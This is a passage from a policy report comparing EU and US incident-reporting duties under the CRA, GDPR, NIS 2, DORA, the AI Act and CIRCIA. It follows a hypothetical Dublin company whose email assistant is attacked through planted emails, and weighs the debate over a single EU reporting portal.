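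Suppose a researcher demonstrates the attack on her own inbox and reports it at 09:00 on Monday, and the logs contain no sign of anyone else using it. None of the reports in the table would be due. The duty to report depends on active exploitation under the CRA, a breach under the GDPR and California's law, and an incident under NIS 2. The company can report the flaw voluntarily, and the Irish CSIRT can help coordinate disclosure.

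The company still has to deal with the flaw under its security duties in the GDPR and NIS 2, but neither sets a deadline in hours for doing so. It also has to be sure that its logs would show whether anyone had already exploited the flaw, because a company with poor logs is less likely to discover earlier misuse. If an engineer discovers on Wednesday afternoon that someone used the same trick in November, the reporting periods start on Wednesday afternoon.

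### If the service ran only in a browser

Without the phone app, the company would normally have no product covered by the CRA, so it would not have to file any CRA reports or give users the CRA notice. Its NIS 2, GDPR and California duties would remain. The Irish CSIRT would still learn of the attack by Tuesday morning, although the NIS 2 reports concern the incident and its effects more than the flaw itself.

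If the company also had only 30 employees and modest revenue, it usually wouldn't have to file the NIS 2 reports either. Its first report to any authority would then be the GDPR notification on Thursday, and it wouldn't have to report to any cybersecurity agency.

### If a bank used the assistant

A Dublin bank that gives the assistant to its staff is the controller for their emails, and the company is its processor. The company must tell the bank about the breach without undue delay, and the bank notifies the Data Protection Commission within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The company must still file its own CRA and NIS 2 reports.

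The bank must also decide whether the incident is major under DORA. If the assistant only drafts replies about meetings, the incident probably isn't major, and the bank just records it. If the assistant prepares customers' payments, the bank probably has to report the incident to the Central Bank of Ireland.

Suppose the company calls the bank at 11:00 on Monday and the bank classifies the incident as major at 15:00. The bank's first notification is due at 19:00, fourteen hours before the company's own first reports. If the bank sends it at 19:00, an intermediate report is due by 19:00 on Thursday and a final one a month after that. The bank sends no NIS 2 report, because DORA replaces NIS 2's reporting rules for banks. It has to use standard DORA forms, which the EU published in February 2025 along with rules on content and time limits, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2025).

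The bank needs details from the company while the company is preparing its own reports. A sensible contract would require the company to call within a few hours and name someone who can answer the bank's questions.

### If the system were high-risk and the year were 2028

Suppose that in 2028 the company launches a version that reads job applications and ranks the candidates, then learns of the same attack at 09:00 on Thursday 7 December. Recruitment is a high-risk use, so Article 73 of the AI Act now applies. If the theft is a serious incident, the company must report it by 22 December to the market surveillance authority in each country where it happened.

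Article 73 contains a provision to limit duplicate reports. If the provider of a system for a use in Annex III, such as recruitment, has equivalent reporting duties under another EU law, it needs to report under Article 73 only breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. According to Taylor Wessing (2025), the other laws listed in the Commission's draft guidance are DORA, NIS 2, the directive on critical entities and the medical-device rules. The law firm Jones Walker warns that companies' AI, legal and compliance teams will still have to coordinate.

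The provision would not help the Dublin company much. Data protection is a fundamental right, so a theft of applicants' data falls into the one category that providers must still report under Article 73. The provision is more useful when an attack on an AI system disrupts an electricity network, because a NIS 2 report can then replace the Article 73 report. It also favours larger companies, because a provider that is too small for NIS 2 and has no equivalent duty under another law must report every kind of serious incident under the AI Act.

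The company might argue that it has nothing to report under Article 73. The AI Act refers to an infringement of obligations, and the EU's Court of Justice has held that a leak does not by itself prove inadequate security under the GDPR. If the company believes its security was adequate, it could therefore notify the Data Protection Commission of a breach while denying any infringement. This argument is plausible, but the company would have to judge its own conduct within 15 days. Reporting without admitting an infringement would be safer.

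According to Taylor Wessing, an employer that uses the system and identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, which the draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* explains that if the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the employer takes on the provider's reporting duties. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission immediately.

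### Common templates for NIS 2 and GDPR reports

The European Commission's *NIS2 Cooperation Group adopts common templates for incident reporting* (2026) announced on 26 May that member states, the Commission and ENISA had agreed on common templates for NIS 2 incident reports. The Commission plans to make them mandatory through an implementing act, according to Ropes & Gray's *NIS2 and GDPR reporting templates*. The law firm says it is not yet clear how much detail the templates will require or how companies will submit them.

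The European Data Protection Board adopted its own template for GDPR breaches on 10 June and opened it for consultation until 5 August. National authorities can choose whether to use it. The template has fields for more information than Article 33 requires, and Ropes & Gray warns that it could turn into a regulatory questionnaire that companies must complete within 72 hours.

Neither template would reduce the number of reports the Dublin company has to file. Its main establishment is in Ireland, so it already files one GDPR notification for the whole EU. The GDPR template would help a company with no EU establishment more, because it could reuse one set of answers for many authorities. In Germany alone, such a company may have to notify the authorities of up to sixteen federal states.

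### The proposed single entry point

The Commission proposed a more ambitious change in November 2025. Companies would submit reports under NIS 2, the GDPR, DORA and the directive on critical entities through one platform run by ENISA, which would send them to the national authorities. The proposal left out AI incident reports, as Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* points out, so companies would still submit Article 73 reports separately. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* says companies would start using the platform 18 to 24 months after the law entered into force.

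The law firm Alston & Bird says the platform would change how companies file reports but not when they are due. A separate part of the Commission's proposal would extend the GDPR deadline to 96 hours and require notification only of breaches likely to create a high risk. The Dublin company would then have until 09:00 on Friday to notify the Data Protection Commission, but its first two reports would still be due on Tuesday.

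In March, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden objected to the EU platform in their *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). They argued that it would complicate national systems that already work, and that storing reports from 27 countries together would create a serious security risk. They wanted ENISA to run only a website explaining where to report. In June, Agence Europe's *Trade secrets, rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents* reported similar objections from several member states.

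The Council, where the member states negotiate, adopted its position on 21 October. It wants an entry point in each country and an EU-level information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). The Council and Parliament cannot begin talks until Parliament agrees on its own position. In July, CENTR (2026), the association of Europe's national domain registries, thought Parliament was inclined to keep the EU platform. Parliament has since paused its negotiations because of a split in its largest group, the European People's Party, according to Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*. In December 2026 the single entry point is therefore still a proposal, and ENISA's existing platform handles only CRA reports.

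A national entry point would suit the Dublin company about as well as an EU one. CENTR argues that most EU companies report in the country where they are established, so an EU platform would mainly benefit foreign companies. Ropes & Gray, by contrast, describes a cloud provider that has to report under NIS 2 in every relevant country. CENTR's account fits cloud providers better, because NIS 2 puts them under the jurisdiction of the country where they have their main EU establishment.

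### American efforts to harmonise reporting

In 2023, the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal incident-reporting requirements, run by 22 agencies. CIRCIA is the main attempt to reduce the overlap. It will let an organisation skip a report to CISA if it must already give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time, and that agency has an agreement with CISA to share it. This exception has no practical effect until the final rule is in force.

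The federal effort would not help the Dublin company in any case, because the company's American duties come from state laws, which the effort does not cover. If the attacker had also taken data from residents of New York and Texas, the company would have to check each state's deadline and list of protected data.

### Whether duplicate reports waste the hours needed for repair

The engineers needed to stop the attack are also the people who can explain it to the authorities. By Thursday morning the Dublin company has to send two reports on the flaw, two on the incident and one on the data breach, many of them containing the same facts. Ropes & Gray accepts the need to report but objects to the time response teams spend entering the same information into several forms and portals. *Digital omnibus* (2026), by the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE, adds that inconsistent deadlines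 force companies to file premature updates, and calls for one template and one entry point that also covers the AI Act.

The Commission estimates that a single entry point would save about €41.5 million a year across 160,000 organisations covered by NIS 2, or about €260 each, assuming it halves reporting costs, according to a presentation published by the Council of the EU. The average understates the burden on a company under attack, because most of the 160,000 have nothing to report in a given year. It also leaves out savings under other laws. But it suggests that the cost of filing is modest for the economy as a whole.

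Supporters of separate reports reply that each authority needs different facts. The CSIRT needs the wording of the planted emails so that it can warn other companies. The Data Protection Commission needs to know whose letters leaked and what could happen to those people, while a bank's supervisor needs to know whether payments are at risk. A single short form could leave out what one of them needs most. The six governments also argue that reporting is part of getting help, since the national CSIRT that receives a victim's report also assists the victim. CENTR similarly argues that NIS 2's staged reports keep the company and the authority in contact.

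This reply is a good reason for authorities to ask different questions, but not for them to ask the same question five times. A common form could record the time of the attack, the method and the repairs once, with a short extra page for each authority. The six governments also want common definitions, better-aligned deadlines and a common set of data, so the two sides disagree more about who should run the portal than about the form.

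Even a good portal would leave the hardest work to the company. Before Tuesday morning it has to decide whether it is a cloud provider and whether the software behind its app is part of a product. It also has to start working out what 4,000 people's emails contained. Clearer definitions would save it more time than a shared login. Participants quoted in *EU single portal faces battle to unify cyber incident reporting* similarly warned that the Commission's planned portal would not necessarily simplify what financial firms have to do.
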